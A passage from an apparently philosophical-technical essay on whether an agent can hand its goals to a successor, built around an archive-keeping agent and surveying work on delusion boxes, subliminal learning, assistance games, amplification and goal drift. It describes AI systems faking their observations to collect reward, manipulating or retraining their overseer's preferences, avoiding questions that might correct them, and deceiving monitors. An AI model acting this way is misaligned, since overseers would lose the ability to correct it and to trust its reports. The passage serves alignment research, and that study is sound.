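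Salib thinks such mistakes are the default for highly capable agents. Many goals correlate with the intended one in training, and a learner will probably find one of those first and build on it. It is also easier to plan around food than around the number of one's descendants. Developers may discard systems that pursue the score too directly, because such systems appear to be cheating. These reasons don't show how often the problem will arise, and Salib admits that real learned goals would seldom look as coherent as a love of bending. Premise (1) still holds, because it needs only the weaker claim that an objective satisfied by both bending and casting can't determine which of them a successor will value.

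### Pointing at the goal

The archive agent could keep its appraiser running and have its successor refer to the appraiser. In a simple version, the appraiser scores the collection every day and sends the score over a wire to the successor, whose goal is to receive high scores. Reinforcement learning represents goals roughly this way. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) objects that, in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected rewards, whatever their makers meant the rewards to represent.

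Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out when such an agent would cheat. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Let r be the average reward that the agent expects if it doesn't use the box, and P the probability it assigns to the box existing. Programming the box to report the maximum reward of 1 is worth at least P. Doing without the box is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

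P > 1 / (2 − r).

A successor that could earn 0.6 honestly would cheat once it was about 71 per cent sure that it could.

Dewey's alternative is an observation-utility agent, which has a utility function U defined on histories of its actions and observations. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(h | a) × U(h), summed over possible histories h.

A reward-seeking agent would use the total reward in h instead of U(h). An agent that uses U(h) doesn't depend on a score from outside, so it has no reward signal to take over. When it considers replacing U with something easier to satisfy, it judges the resulting history by its current U, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does, and gives the plan a low value if the records would rot.

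This removes the kind of wireheading in which an agent tampers with whatever does the scoring, but the agent can still tamper with the evidence. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess agent that finds a bug that would let it reset its own utility function. A realistic agent would leave the function alone, but their theorem doesn't rule out the agent changing the chessboard program so that it reports wins. Ring and Orseau similarly conclude that an agent whose goal depends only on its observations will use the delusion box if faking success is quicker than achieving it. In the archive, such a successor might hang a photograph of full shelves in front of the storeroom camera.

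A utility function U that also depends on actions could give that history a lower score. Everitt and colleagues see this as the main advantage of utility functions over rewards. But U would have to give low scores to the photograph trick and any other trick that a cleverer successor might think of. The archive agent would also need to supply U, and it has no such function to write down.

Suppose the agent makes U the pointer "keep whatever the appraiser in the basement would accept". If "the appraiser" means whichever program is in the basement at the time, the successor can satisfy U by installing a program that accepts everything. The agent can prevent this by specifying the program as it was on the day of the handover. The successor then gains nothing by replacing the program, because it would still judge its choices by the original. But the original accepts too much on quiet mornings,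 and those mistakes are now part of the successor's goal. The original will also never learn about kinds of material that didn't exist on that day.

The agent could point to what it would have concluded after further thought. That might correct the mistakes, but its conclusions would depend on the evidence it saw, so a successor that selected the evidence could influence them. Demski and Garrabrant want a stable pointer to value, which would have to prevent such interference and still lead the successor to the right answer in cases the predecessor never considered. How to build one is an open problem.

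### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

A language model can pass a preference to another model through training data that doesn't mention it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls.

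*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, by Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), followed much the same procedure. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything else, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction about the animal. They then asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

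Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the shared starting point. A simple case shows why this might matter. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount Δ. Their outputs then differ by roughly JΔ, where J is a matrix that converts small changes in parameters into changes in output. If the student takes a small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference in outputs, its parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and Δ is

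Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher in general, and the preference for owls may come along. The original theory covers only a single step from shared parameters. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports evidence, from a small task with handwritten digits, that a similar alignment can last through longer training.

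*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect inside language models. An instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activity in a similar direction. Undoing the student's shift along that direction removed over half of the acquired preference. For four of the 16 animals tested (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the corresponding direction to a Qwen model artificially produced no preference, and, as this predicted, none of the four preferences passed from teacher to student. The archive agent's judgement about the grocers' receipts seems unlikely to reduce to a shift in one direction.

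Early results suggested that teacher and student had to share a base model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still says the effect doesn't occur otherwise, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found it substantially weaker between different models. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed that a shared base isn't strictly necessary. They compared students trained on numbers from biased teachers with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When small Pythia models shared a base, 97 per cent of the students preferred the target animal more than any control did, and the median increase in its probability among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student had different initial parameters and saw their pretraining data in a different order, the figures were 19 per cent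 and 0.8 points.

Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for models with the same base, however, when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, and not just from the numbers it generated. So a successor with a different base might still acquire some of its predecessor's preferences, but the predecessor could not infer how much from the strength of its own. Teachers with about equally strong preferences passed on very different amounts, depending on where the preference had appeared in their training documents. Swapping teacher and student could also change the result a great deal.

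Small changes in the setting matter too. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, always including a standard opening instruction that gave the model's name and maker. With that instruction present, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers about animals in the best configuration. Without it, the figure was 12.9 per cent, not far above the untrained model's 8.9 per cent. The effect also vanished when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small set of added ones, though Tang and colleagues did get it with full training in Pythia.

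These experiments still matter for premise (1) because they show that a successor can acquire a preference without anyone stating it, and even without any data that is obviously about it. An archive agent that trained a close relative of itself on its own output might pass on some of its taste for receipts in the same way, but it would have little control over what else it passed on. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits tend to transfer together, and Cloud and colleagues found that harmful behaviour could also pass through innocuous data.

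Researchers could tell that the owl preference had been passed on because they knew to ask about owls. The archive agent has no list of preferences to test for, and a test on a sample of familiar boxes would not make up for that. It would also face the same problem at the next handover. Most of this research covers a single teacher and student, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* lists whether traits survive several rounds as an open question. If each handover kept nine-tenths of a preference's strength, only about a third would remain after ten handovers.

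## Leaving the successor to learn the goal

The archive agent may be a poor judge of its own goal, and a more capable successor might be a better one. So the agent could build a successor whose only aim is to do what its predecessor wants, and let the successor work out what that is.

### One payoff, known to one player

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this arrangement as a game between a human and a robot. Here the predecessor takes the human's part and the successor the robot's. Before the first move, chance sets the state of the world, s, and a parameter θ that fixes the goal. Both players know how likely each value of θ was, but only the human sees which one came up. In every round both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same payoff:

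R(s, human's action, robot's action; θ).

The human and the robot share the payoff, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the rules reward neither activity directly. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches someone and infers the goal behind the behaviour. If it then adopts that goal as its own, a robot that watches someone make coffee ends up wanting coffee for itself. The method also assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, which is seldom a good way to teach.

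Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with paper clips and staples. Each paper clip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out thinking that any θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The human makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot correctly infers that the human values the two kinds almost equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. With the best pair of strategies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

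Now suppose the archive successor has narrowed its predecessor's goal to two candidates: either the texts matter, or the original documents do.

| Successor's choice | Value if texts matter | Value if originals matter |
|---|---|---|
| Scan everything and discard the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Keep the paper | 4 | 8 |

It begins with a probability of 0.5 for each. Then it sees the predecessor spend an afternoon mending a torn letter that it had already transcribed. The successor thinks its predecessor would do this with probability 0.9 if originals mattered and 0.3 if only texts did. By Bayes' rule, the probability that originals matter rises to

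(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

Keeping the paper is now worth 7 on average and discarding it 2.5. The successor could also ask, though the delay would subtract 0.5. If it can rely on the answer, asking is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 10 − 0.5 = 8 on average, so it asks before acting. It would stop asking once it was about 92 per cent sure that originals mattered.

### A helper for a toddler

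The human is assumed to know θ, but only has to act on it, not describe it. An agent whose goal is hidden from it, or too long to write down, could therefore still take the human's role. Watching the agent may even work better than asking it, since the early Qwen3 models chose by their new preferences before they could report them well. The successor does need a theory of how goals lead to choices, because behaviour alone doesn't determine a goal, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did best when it expected the human to be competent but imperfect. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection it couldn't distinguish between the many goals that lead to the same perfect route.

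Mistaken answers reduce the value of asking, sometimes to nothing. In the archive example, if the predecessor answers correctly less than 80 per cent of the time, the successor will keep the paper whatever the answer. Asking is worth the delay only if the answer is right at least about 87 per cent of the time.

An answer can be mistaken only if the question has a correct answer, and a question about what someone wants may not have one. Demski and Garrabrant, in the text that MIRI published, imagine playing the game with a toddler. A toddler may want to wear the red boots and also to go barefoot. It may want someone to feed the monster under the bed, which no real action could do. It says yes when asked whether it wants to go to the park, and yes again when asked whether it wants to stay with its bricks. No value of θ fits all of this, so the helper has to treat some of the toddler's behaviour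 as error, and it has a lot of freedom in choosing which.

The archive agent might look much like this to its successor. Its preferences among the registers, recordings and photographs are circular, and it thinks of the land registry's deeds as fixed documents. Demski and Garrabrant add that a more capable helper has to be "bigger" than the agent it helps, but then the smaller agent can hardly supervise it.

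Parents help toddlers well enough without solving any of this, mostly by relying on their own ideas of what is good for a child. But a successor that relied on its own idea of a good archive would be following a goal that its predecessor never gave it.

### Preferences with gaps

Most of the recent theory still assumes that the human knows the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives the example of a person and a robot building one of two block shapes, and the person knows which one. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change from round to round, but the human sees each new preference, and the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't influence it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) shows that deep reinforcement learning can solve complex assistance games, but the method needs a model of how a person will respond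 to the assistant. Models in earlier work could differ significantly from real people.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) drops the assumption that the human can always rank two options. In its model, the human may have several utility functions at once. Suppose the archive agent compares a box of letters with a box of council minutes. The letters score 8 for historical interest and 2 for usefulness to readers, and the minutes score 3 and 6. Neither box is better on both counts, so the agent may find them incomparable.

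If forced to choose, the agent must give historical interest some weight w and usefulness the rest. It picks the letters when w is above 4/9. If w varies between occasions, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent picks the letters about 71 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes a single utility function will mistake these reversals for errors, although the agent would never reverse its choice if one box were better on both counts. The usual method of training language models on human preferences forces such choices by making people say which of two answers is better.

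A successor's uncertainty about the goal affects whether it will defer to its predecessor. In the model that Benavoli and colleagues analyze, a robot can act at once, do nothing, or leave the decision to a human. If the robot treats its estimate of the human's utility as certain, it expects to gain nothing by deferring and to lose something whenever the human makes a mistake. They prove that such a robot never defers to a human who seems error-prone. They also simulated 1,000 cases, each with 30 noisy preferences, and the robot without any uncertainty never deferred. If the human may call two options incomparable, a rational human no longer seems error-prone, and deferring is at least as good as any other action.

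Even then, the robot may not defer, since acting alone may be incomparable with deferring. The human in the model also has definite utility functions, though more than one. A toddler whose answer depends on the wording of the question would still seem to be making mistakes.

### Mistaking the goal or changing it

A successor that learns from its predecessor has to be able to identify it. MIRI warns that a merely decent method of recognising humans could lead back to wireheading. Suppose the archive successor treats every action under the predecessor's login as the predecessor's choice. Each night a maintenance script uses that login to delete 40,000 temporary files, and the successor concludes that its predecessor likes deleting things. The successor might also realise that it could use the login itself to make the predecessor appear to want whatever is easiest to provide.

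Even a successor that correctly identifies its predecessor may change what the predecessor wants. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking it. A system that aims to satisfy human preferences could have a reason to hand out the drug, since people's only remaining preference would be easy to satisfy. The archive successor could get a similar result by retraining its predecessor's appraiser on trade catalogues until the appraiser preferred them to everything else.

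Fixing the goal as it stood at the handover would prevent this, but the predecessor could then never change its mind for good reasons. To allow some changes and forbid others, the successor would need to tell advice from manipulation. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews attempts to define the difference and finds none that works well enough. As a stopgap, Max Harms suggested penalising an AI system for advice as well as manipulation, which would discourage it even from teaching someone the history of philosophy. A system could instead be built to have no interest in what people end up wanting, but explaining something well requires some concern for whether the listener understands it, and what people believe affects what they want. The post suggests that manipulation has no precise definition that would help.

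### Steering the lesson

A successor can also interfere with its own learning. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) considers an agent that assigns each possible utility function a probability of being correct. In one example, the agent gives equal probability to a utility function that values cakes and one that values deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which utility function is correct.

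If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it expects to bake one cake half the time and cause three deaths the other half. It values these outcomes at 0.5 and 1.5 under its present, divided values, for an average of 1, so it doesn't ask. The mistake is to judge future actions by present values. If the agent judges each outcome by the values it would then hold, asking is worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, and it asks.

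This correction fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it is sure that the programmers will say "cake". Asking is then worth 1, but if it doesn't ask, it remains evenly split and can still expect 1.5 from three deaths, so it avoids the question. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would be eager to hear "cake" and might give up something to get that answer. A capable agent could also choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or word the question to get the answer it prefers.

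Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u and every action a,

expected probability that u is correct, after a = probability that u is correct now.

An agent that meets this condition and is certain the answer will be "cake" must already believe that cake is the right option. The condition also has to hold given any particular fact. Otherwise the agent might avoid hearing that the right option is whichever is harder to make, a statement partly about values and partly about facts.

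The game with θ satisfies the condition because chance fixes θ before the first move, so asking can reveal θ but can't alter it. The problem returns if "the correct goal" means whatever the predecessor eventually says, since asking could then change the goal. That may be the only meaning available when the predecessor is a toddler, or an archive agent with no settled view.

Armstrong also describes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goal. When it switches from u to v, its score includes a compensating payment:

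new score = v − (expected v after the switch) + (expected u without the switch).

If the agent expects 6 units of utility from u and 2 from v, it receives 4 extra units when it switches to v. It therefore expects 6 either way and has no reason to prevent or encourage the switch. But until the switch, it also has no reason to protect anything that matters only under v. If a successor running an archive were due to learn tomorrow that original documents matter, it would still pulp them today to save a little storage space. Armstrong acknowledges other problems, including that the agent may not preserve the mechanism that updates its goal, or may build other agents that lack it.

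### Checking the procedure instead

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues end by hoping for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose". A proof of convergence needs a definition of the right purpose. Their game defines it as θ, so a theorem could state that the robot's estimate approaches θ. The archive agent would have to supply its own definition, but it turned to a learning successor because it had none. Premise (2) therefore applies to a procedure for learning a goal as well as to a goal written down in advance.

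The best reply is that a procedure may be easier to state and check than the goal it is meant to find. An editor who reads no Hungarian can check that two translators worked separately and produced the same English. Similarly, one can check whether an agent obeys Armstrong's condition without knowing whether cake or death is right. MIRI mentions another example from Tom Everitt and colleagues. In standard reinforcement learning, feedback about a situation comes from that situation, so a photograph placed over a storeroom's camera can make the feedback show that all is well. In a decoupled design, the feedback comes from somewhere else, such as a reader who asked for a letter and didn't get it. The agent can then learn the right values even if some of the feedback is corrupt.

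Checks like these rule out particular faults, but they don't show that the procedure will find the right goal, which Armstrong calls the much bigger part of the challenge. An agent could obey his condition and still settle on death as its goal if the evidence supported it.

The reply works best when the predecessor's choices reveal a settled goal and the predecessor can recognise a bad result. The archive agent could let a successor learn from its past decisions, then test the successor on a sample of familiar boxes. This helps much less with questions on which the agent has no view, such as what it would mean to preserve the land registry's deeds.

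For those questions, the agent could decide to accept whatever the procedure concludes, as people accept the winner of a fair lottery without separately testing who deserved to win. The procedure's result would then be the agent's goal by definition, and premise (1) would no longer apply. But the agent would have to trust the procedure a good deal, particularly if the result could depend on which questions the successor chose to ask.

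### Enlarging the predecessor

In amplification, the predecessor becomes more capable by using many copies of its own reasoning, rather than by building a new mind that has to learn its values. Demski and Garrabrant describe a proposal by Paul Christiano in which the original agent is simulated many times in a large tree. Each copy splits a problem into parts and passes them on to other copies.

Suppose the archive agent can judge one box in an hour and receives an estate of 10,000 boxes in 100 crates. One copy gives each crate to another copy, and each of those gives its 100 boxes to 100 more copies, one box each. With 10,101 copies working in parallel, the agent can judge the estate in a few hours. It never has to state its goal, because every copy has the original's judgement and does work the original could have done.

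The agent does need to know how to divide the problem. A letter in crate 12 may be valuable only because it answers one in crate 80, and a copy that judges a single box won't see both. Small errors can also build up. If a conclusion depends on 100 copies all being right, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of error, they will all be right only about 37 per cent of the time. A second opinion helps with independent errors, but copies that share a bias towards accepting boxes on quiet mornings will all make the same mistake.

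Demski and Garrabrant worry more about whether the agent can divide problems without creating harmful subcomputations. With so much computing power, a copy might search millions of storage plans for the one that scores best by some rough measure. The agent would then be relying on a plan selected by a powerful search, with all the risks of Goodhart's law, even though every copy had the right values. To avoid this, the small agent would have to know which methods of reasoning are safe at a scale it has never worked at.

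### Tiling with values nobody yet knows

Existing tiling theorems allow for a limited form of uncertainty about values. Demski and colleagues treat the utility u as a random variable, so the theorems would still apply if the archive agent gave the texts goal a probability of 0.25 and the originals goal 0.75. But the agent would need a list of candidate goals, each precise enough to score every outcome, and it has no reason to think the right goal is on any list it can write.

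Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot is uncertain about human values, but the humans have to know them. Demski hopes to describe how an AI system could align with people who are themselves uncertain about their values, and he suspects this would also solve the problem of getting AI systems to accept correction. He plans to combine value learning with what he calls open-minded updatelessness.

An ordinary updateless agent keeps to the policy that looked best according to its prior, the beliefs it started with. Demski and colleagues illustrate the advantage of this with a perfect predictor that tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Paying on heads therefore earns the agent $45 on average. An agent that reconsiders after seeing heads will refuse to pay, so it won't get the $100 when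 the coin lands tails.

The disadvantage is that the agent depends heavily on its prior. *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* considers a case where humans have narrowed their own prior to two possibilities, P₁ and P₂, and can't tell which better represents their beliefs, but a superintelligent AI could. Acting on an even mixture of the two might be catastrophic by the standards of P₁.

Suppose that under P₂ a fungus in old paper will probably destroy the whole archive, that under P₁ this is very unlikely, and that nobody can test for it in time. Burning the paper scores −50 under P₁ and 1,000 under P₂, while keeping it scores 10 under P₁ and −1,000 under P₂. Under an even mixture of the two, burning scores 475 and keeping scores −495. A strictly updateless successor would therefore burn the paper even after establishing that its predecessor's real beliefs were P₁, whereas an open-minded one would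 adopt P₁ and keep the paper.

A commenter on the post objected that no general rule can separate safe updates from unsafe ones. Some environment could always penalise the update that the agent thinks is safe, much as the predictor penalises an agent that reconsiders after heads. On any single decision, the agent must choose between the benefits of learning and those of commitment. Demski replied that he was comfortable assuming that such environments don't occur to get clean results, provided the theory also handled them reasonably sensibly. He also suggested that an agent could get some of both benefits over many similar decisions.

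Updatelessness also requires the predecessor, which is the smaller agent, to evaluate responses to every possible observation, as MIRI points out. This is a much larger task than choosing one action. With ten kinds of box and four ways to treat each, the predecessor has to compare over a million complete policies, rather than four treatments for a single box. Demski's list of results in *Understanding Trust: Project Update* does not include a tiling theorem for unknown values.

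## Whether justified confidence can replace a guarantee

The archive agent settles most questions without proof. It can't prove that a new roof will keep the rain off the parish registers, so it checks the builder's past work, weighs the cost and accepts some risk. Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification, argues in the Arbital essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* that an agent can choose a successor in much the same way. If he is right, an agent may never need the kind of guarantee that requires a written criterion.

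### A successor as an ordinary risk

Christiano imagines an agent A that shares our values, represented by a utility function U, and can estimate any quantity as well as we can. A is deciding whether to bring about a future that contains another agent, B, which might be a new design or a later version of A. A can estimate the expected value of U in that future as it would any other quantity. If A doesn't predictably overestimate or underestimate such values, it will give B's existence the right weight and be as cautious as the stakes require.

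The archive agent can decide whether to build a successor without proof that the successor will be good. Suppose it values its own future work at 14, and expects 20 from a good successor and 0 from a bad one. It should build the successor if the chance of a bad one is below 30 per cent. If a bad successor would destroy the collection, an outcome the agent values at −100, the chance has to be below 5 per cent.

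Löb's theorem is much less of a problem for an agent like this, because the agent never has to accept in advance everything it might one day prove. People have no axiom that everything they believe is true, and Christiano thinks they trust themselves only as far as experience has shown them to be trustworthy. He would have an agent treat its own judgement like that of a wise colleague, as strong evidence that other evidence can override. If the agent learns that it gives a statement a probability of 49 per cent, and also learns that the statement is true, it believes the statement.

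Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI. If they don't, they can hand it to a human-level system, which will be as good as a person at judging whether a design is reliable. He also argues that a first agent with a faulty standard of reasoning would not pass the fault on to every successor, because an agent that wants to predict things correctly will come to accept any pattern of reasoning that improves its predictions.

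This reply works better for beliefs than for goals. If the archive agent wrongly believes that a storeroom is dry, mould will eventually reveal the mistake. If it has left legibility out of its stated goal, no failed prediction will expose the omission, because the agent may accurately predict that the letters will become plain text.

### Judging a future without a definition

In Christiano's argument, A only has to judge possible futures, not write U down. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent judges futures this way, and the archive agent could do so with its appraiser. An agent that can recognise good outcomes but not define them can therefore have well-founded confidence in a successor. This is a serious answer to the original argument, whose conclusion is only that the agent has no guarantee.

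But the appraiser may misjudge a future unlike anything it has met. For example, the agent might imagine its successor's archive in ten years, with every letter searchable, undamaged and stored in three copies, but with the originals gone. The appraiser learned to judge archives in a building where the originals were always on the shelf, so it doesn't notice that they are missing, and it approves. Its estimate is too high, and repeating the exercise will produce the same error. Other futures may be too strange for the agent to imagine in enough detail to appraise at all.

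Christiano could reply that a well-calibrated agent allows for its own blind spots. If 5 of its last 100 changes to its procedures looked good beforehand and bad afterwards, it can assume about a 5% chance that the next one will too. That is sensible as long as the next change resembles the earlier ones and the agent eventually notices its mistakes, but both conditions may not hold for a successor with new abilities.

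A's estimates are only as good as ours, and ours contain errors. If people would have approved the plain-text archive, so would A. If the argument's assumptions hold, people lose nothing by letting A decide in their place. The argument starts with an agent that already shares our values, so it addresses whether such an agent could keep those values but not how to build one.

### Testing and watching

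Christiano gives several reasons to think an agent could become confident enough to go ahead. The flaw he worries about most would leave a program working almost exactly as intended, while subtly changing what it aims at and giving it a motive to hide the change. He expects programmers to find this specific kind of bug much easier to avoid than bugs in general. Ordinary testing also helps, since an unforeseen situation is unlikely to defeat several different supervisory systems at once. He also thinks that AI design, unlike computer security, has no adversary searching for rare weaknesses.

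Earlier versions of a system can also monitor later ones. A deceptive successor would have to calculate when deception was worth the risk, and a monitor might detect that calculation. If a change brings only a small gain, the predecessor can evaluate the successor's arguments and finished work.

Monitoring a successor suits an agent that can recognise a good archive but can't fully describe one. If the archive agent saw its successor discarding letters, it would probably recognise at once that something was wrong. To prevent permanent damage, it would still have to be watching early enough and have kept the power to intervene.

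The claim that there is no adversary conflicts with Demski and Garrabrant's view that a powerful search can find adversarial programs without anyone intending it. The letters also show that a successor can do harm while openly following its written rules, so a monitor that looked only for deception would find none.

### Ten steps or a hundred

A small risk at each handover can add up, as small errors did across the copies in amplification. If each handover leaves the goal intact with probability 0.99, and failures are independent, the goal survives n handovers with probability 0.99ⁿ. Over a billion handovers, even a one-in-a-billion risk at each would leave only a 37 per cent chance that the goal survives.

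Christiano thinks talk of billions of changes is misleading and would count them in tens, because improvements compound. If each change makes a system 30 per cent more capable, ten changes multiply its capability by 1.3¹⁰, or almost 14. By then, he argues, the system will be so much better at designing AI that it has made the earlier work obsolete.

| Changes | Capability, at 30% more each time | Goal survives, independent failures | Goal survives, one shared cause of failure |
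|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 times the original | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 190 times | 82% | 99% |
| 100 | about 250 billion times | 37% | 99% |

An agent that makes many small improvements can reduce the number of handovers by releasing them together. If it waits until they would make it 30 per cent faster, it never loses more than 23 per cent of the speed it could have had (1 − 1/1.3), and with steady progress it loses about an eighth overall. But a package of a thousand edits is safer than a thousand separate edits only if testing the package reveals what is wrong with its parts.

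A goal has to survive all hundred changes to reach the last agent, whoever plans them. People have good reason not to plan the hundredth change themselves, since their plans would be obsolete by then, and more capable designers may make the later changes safer. If the risk of losing the goal starts at 1 per cent and halves with each change, the goal has about a 98 per cent chance of surviving an endless series of changes. If the risk stays at 1 per cent, that chance falls towards zero.

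The last column of the table assumes that every handover relies on the same test, which has a 1 per cent chance of being unsound. If the test is sound, no change damages the goal, and if it is unsound, every change does. The risk of damage is therefore 1 per cent whether the agent makes one change or a hundred.

Several checks on the same change are less reliable together when their errors share a cause, as was the case for copies with the same bias. Three reviewers who each miss one bad change in ten will all miss a given bad change one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they have the same blind spot.

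Christiano expects related changes to have highly correlated failures, and he expects different supervisory systems to rarely fail together. Both may be true of ordinary software, but it would be hard for both to be true of the archive agent, because its tests, its appraiser and the old versions that watch the new one all come from an agent with no rule about handwriting. A reader who studies handwriting would be a more useful fourth reviewer than another copy of the agent.

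The agent also needs some basis for the figure of 99 per cent. Ten good handovers in a row are weak evidence for it, since an agent with a 10 per cent risk of failure at each handover would still complete ten in a row 35 per cent of the time.

### Whether small errors grow

A goal might also shift slightly at every handover without ever failing outright. How far it drifts overall then depends on whether the small errors grow, add up or fade.

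Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, took up the model in which Everitt and colleagues had shown that perfect optimisers can safely modify themselves, and made the agents imperfect. The scores for each step again run from 0 to 1, with γ as the discount factor. One of their agents has the right utility function but optimises imperfectly, so that its initial plan may be worth up to ε less than the best one. At step t, the agent it has turned into may be losing as much as

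the smaller of ε / γᵗ⁻¹ and 1 / (1 − γ),

where 1 / (1 − γ) is the value of a perfect future.

The loss can grow because the agent discounts future losses. It counts a loss of δ at step t as only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ today, so an error that looks no bigger than ε now can be far bigger at step t. By then, the agent may have adopted a policy that does nothing to prevent it.

Tětek and colleagues also consider an agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, with an error of at most ε in any situation. Its loss is never more than 2ε / (1 − γ), however long it runs. It keeps making the best choices according to its nearly correct function, and it won't modify itself in a way that looks worse by that function. Mistaken beliefs about the environment also cause a limited loss that doesn't grow, and so does a wrong discount factor. With γ at 0.9, a perfect future is worth 10, and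 the limits look like this:

| Imperfection | Limit on loss at step 1 | At step 23 | At step 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial plan up to 0.1 below the best | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Utility function wrong by up to 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Beliefs wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The limit on the loss from a slightly wrong utility function helps the archive agent only if the error stays small in every possible situation, including those no agent has yet met. The plain-text archive scores near 1 under the written rules but might score near 0 under the true objective. In that case, ε would be about 1 and the limit on the loss would be 20, twice the value of a perfect future.

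Tětek and colleagues analyse the worst case and don't predict that every imperfect optimiser will decay like this. In their model, the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any step, and nobody can correct it. More patient agents also decay more slowly. With γ at 0.99 and an initial error of again 1 per cent of a perfect future, the agent could not lose everything until about step 460. If the agent really cares less about later years, it has lost no more than ε by its own reckoning. The decay is worrying if the agent's designers added the discount only to make planning manageable.

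Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, looks for conditions under which a system's goals would settle down or change only slowly. His metagoals are goals about how a system should manage its other goals. He represents the system as a probability distribution over its possible states, and its self-modification as a function F that turns one distribution into the next. F is a contraction if there is a number c below 1 such that, for any x and y,

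distance between F(x) and F(y) ≤ c × distance between x and y.

Repeated changes then lead to a single fixed point, which further changes leave as it is.

Suppose c is 0.8 and the first revision moves the system's goals by 1 unit. Later revisions move them by at most 0.8, 0.64 and so on, so all the revisions together move them by at most 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 units. The goals do become stable, but they could end up five times as far from the starting point as the first revision took them. Stability in this sense doesn't rule out a lasting change of purpose, such as an archive permanently becoming a museum of trade catalogues.

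For slow change, Goertzel also uses Schauder's theorem. It guarantees that a fixed point exists under certain conditions but gives no procedure for reaching it, so he turns to methods that find an approximate one. Limiting the speed of change doesn't limit the total change, since a goal that changes by 1 per cent at a time could be very different after a hundred changes. He only sketches his proofs, and he hopes for a strong tendency to follow the makers' guidelines rather than an absolute guarantee.

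A simplified formula shows which assumptions separate these models. Let d be the distance between the present goal and the original one. Suppose each change multiplies this distance by c and adds a fresh error of up to e:

new d ≤ c × d + e.

If e is 1 per cent and c is 0.9, the distance never exceeds 10 per cent. With the same e, if c is 1, the distance can reach 100 per cent after 100 changes. If c is 1/0.9, the rate at which losses can grow for the imperfect optimiser in the table, the distance can reach 100 per cent after 24 changes.

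Goertzel's argument relies on a pull that keeps c below 1, which the imperfect optimiser lacks. To keep a goal close to its original form, the pull must also be towards that original, perhaps through a stored copy that every successor consults. The system also needs a way to measure the distance between two goals. The archive agent could compare how two versions judge boxes, but only within the limits of its sample.

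Goertzel suggests that a system that kept its goals stable by his more demanding methods would, as a side effect, continue to understand itself fairly well. That would weaken premise (1) for such a system, but it does little to help an agent that doesn't yet understand its goals. He also doubts that one AI system can reliably guard another at or above human level, because the guard would need suitable motives too.

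### Experiments over several generations

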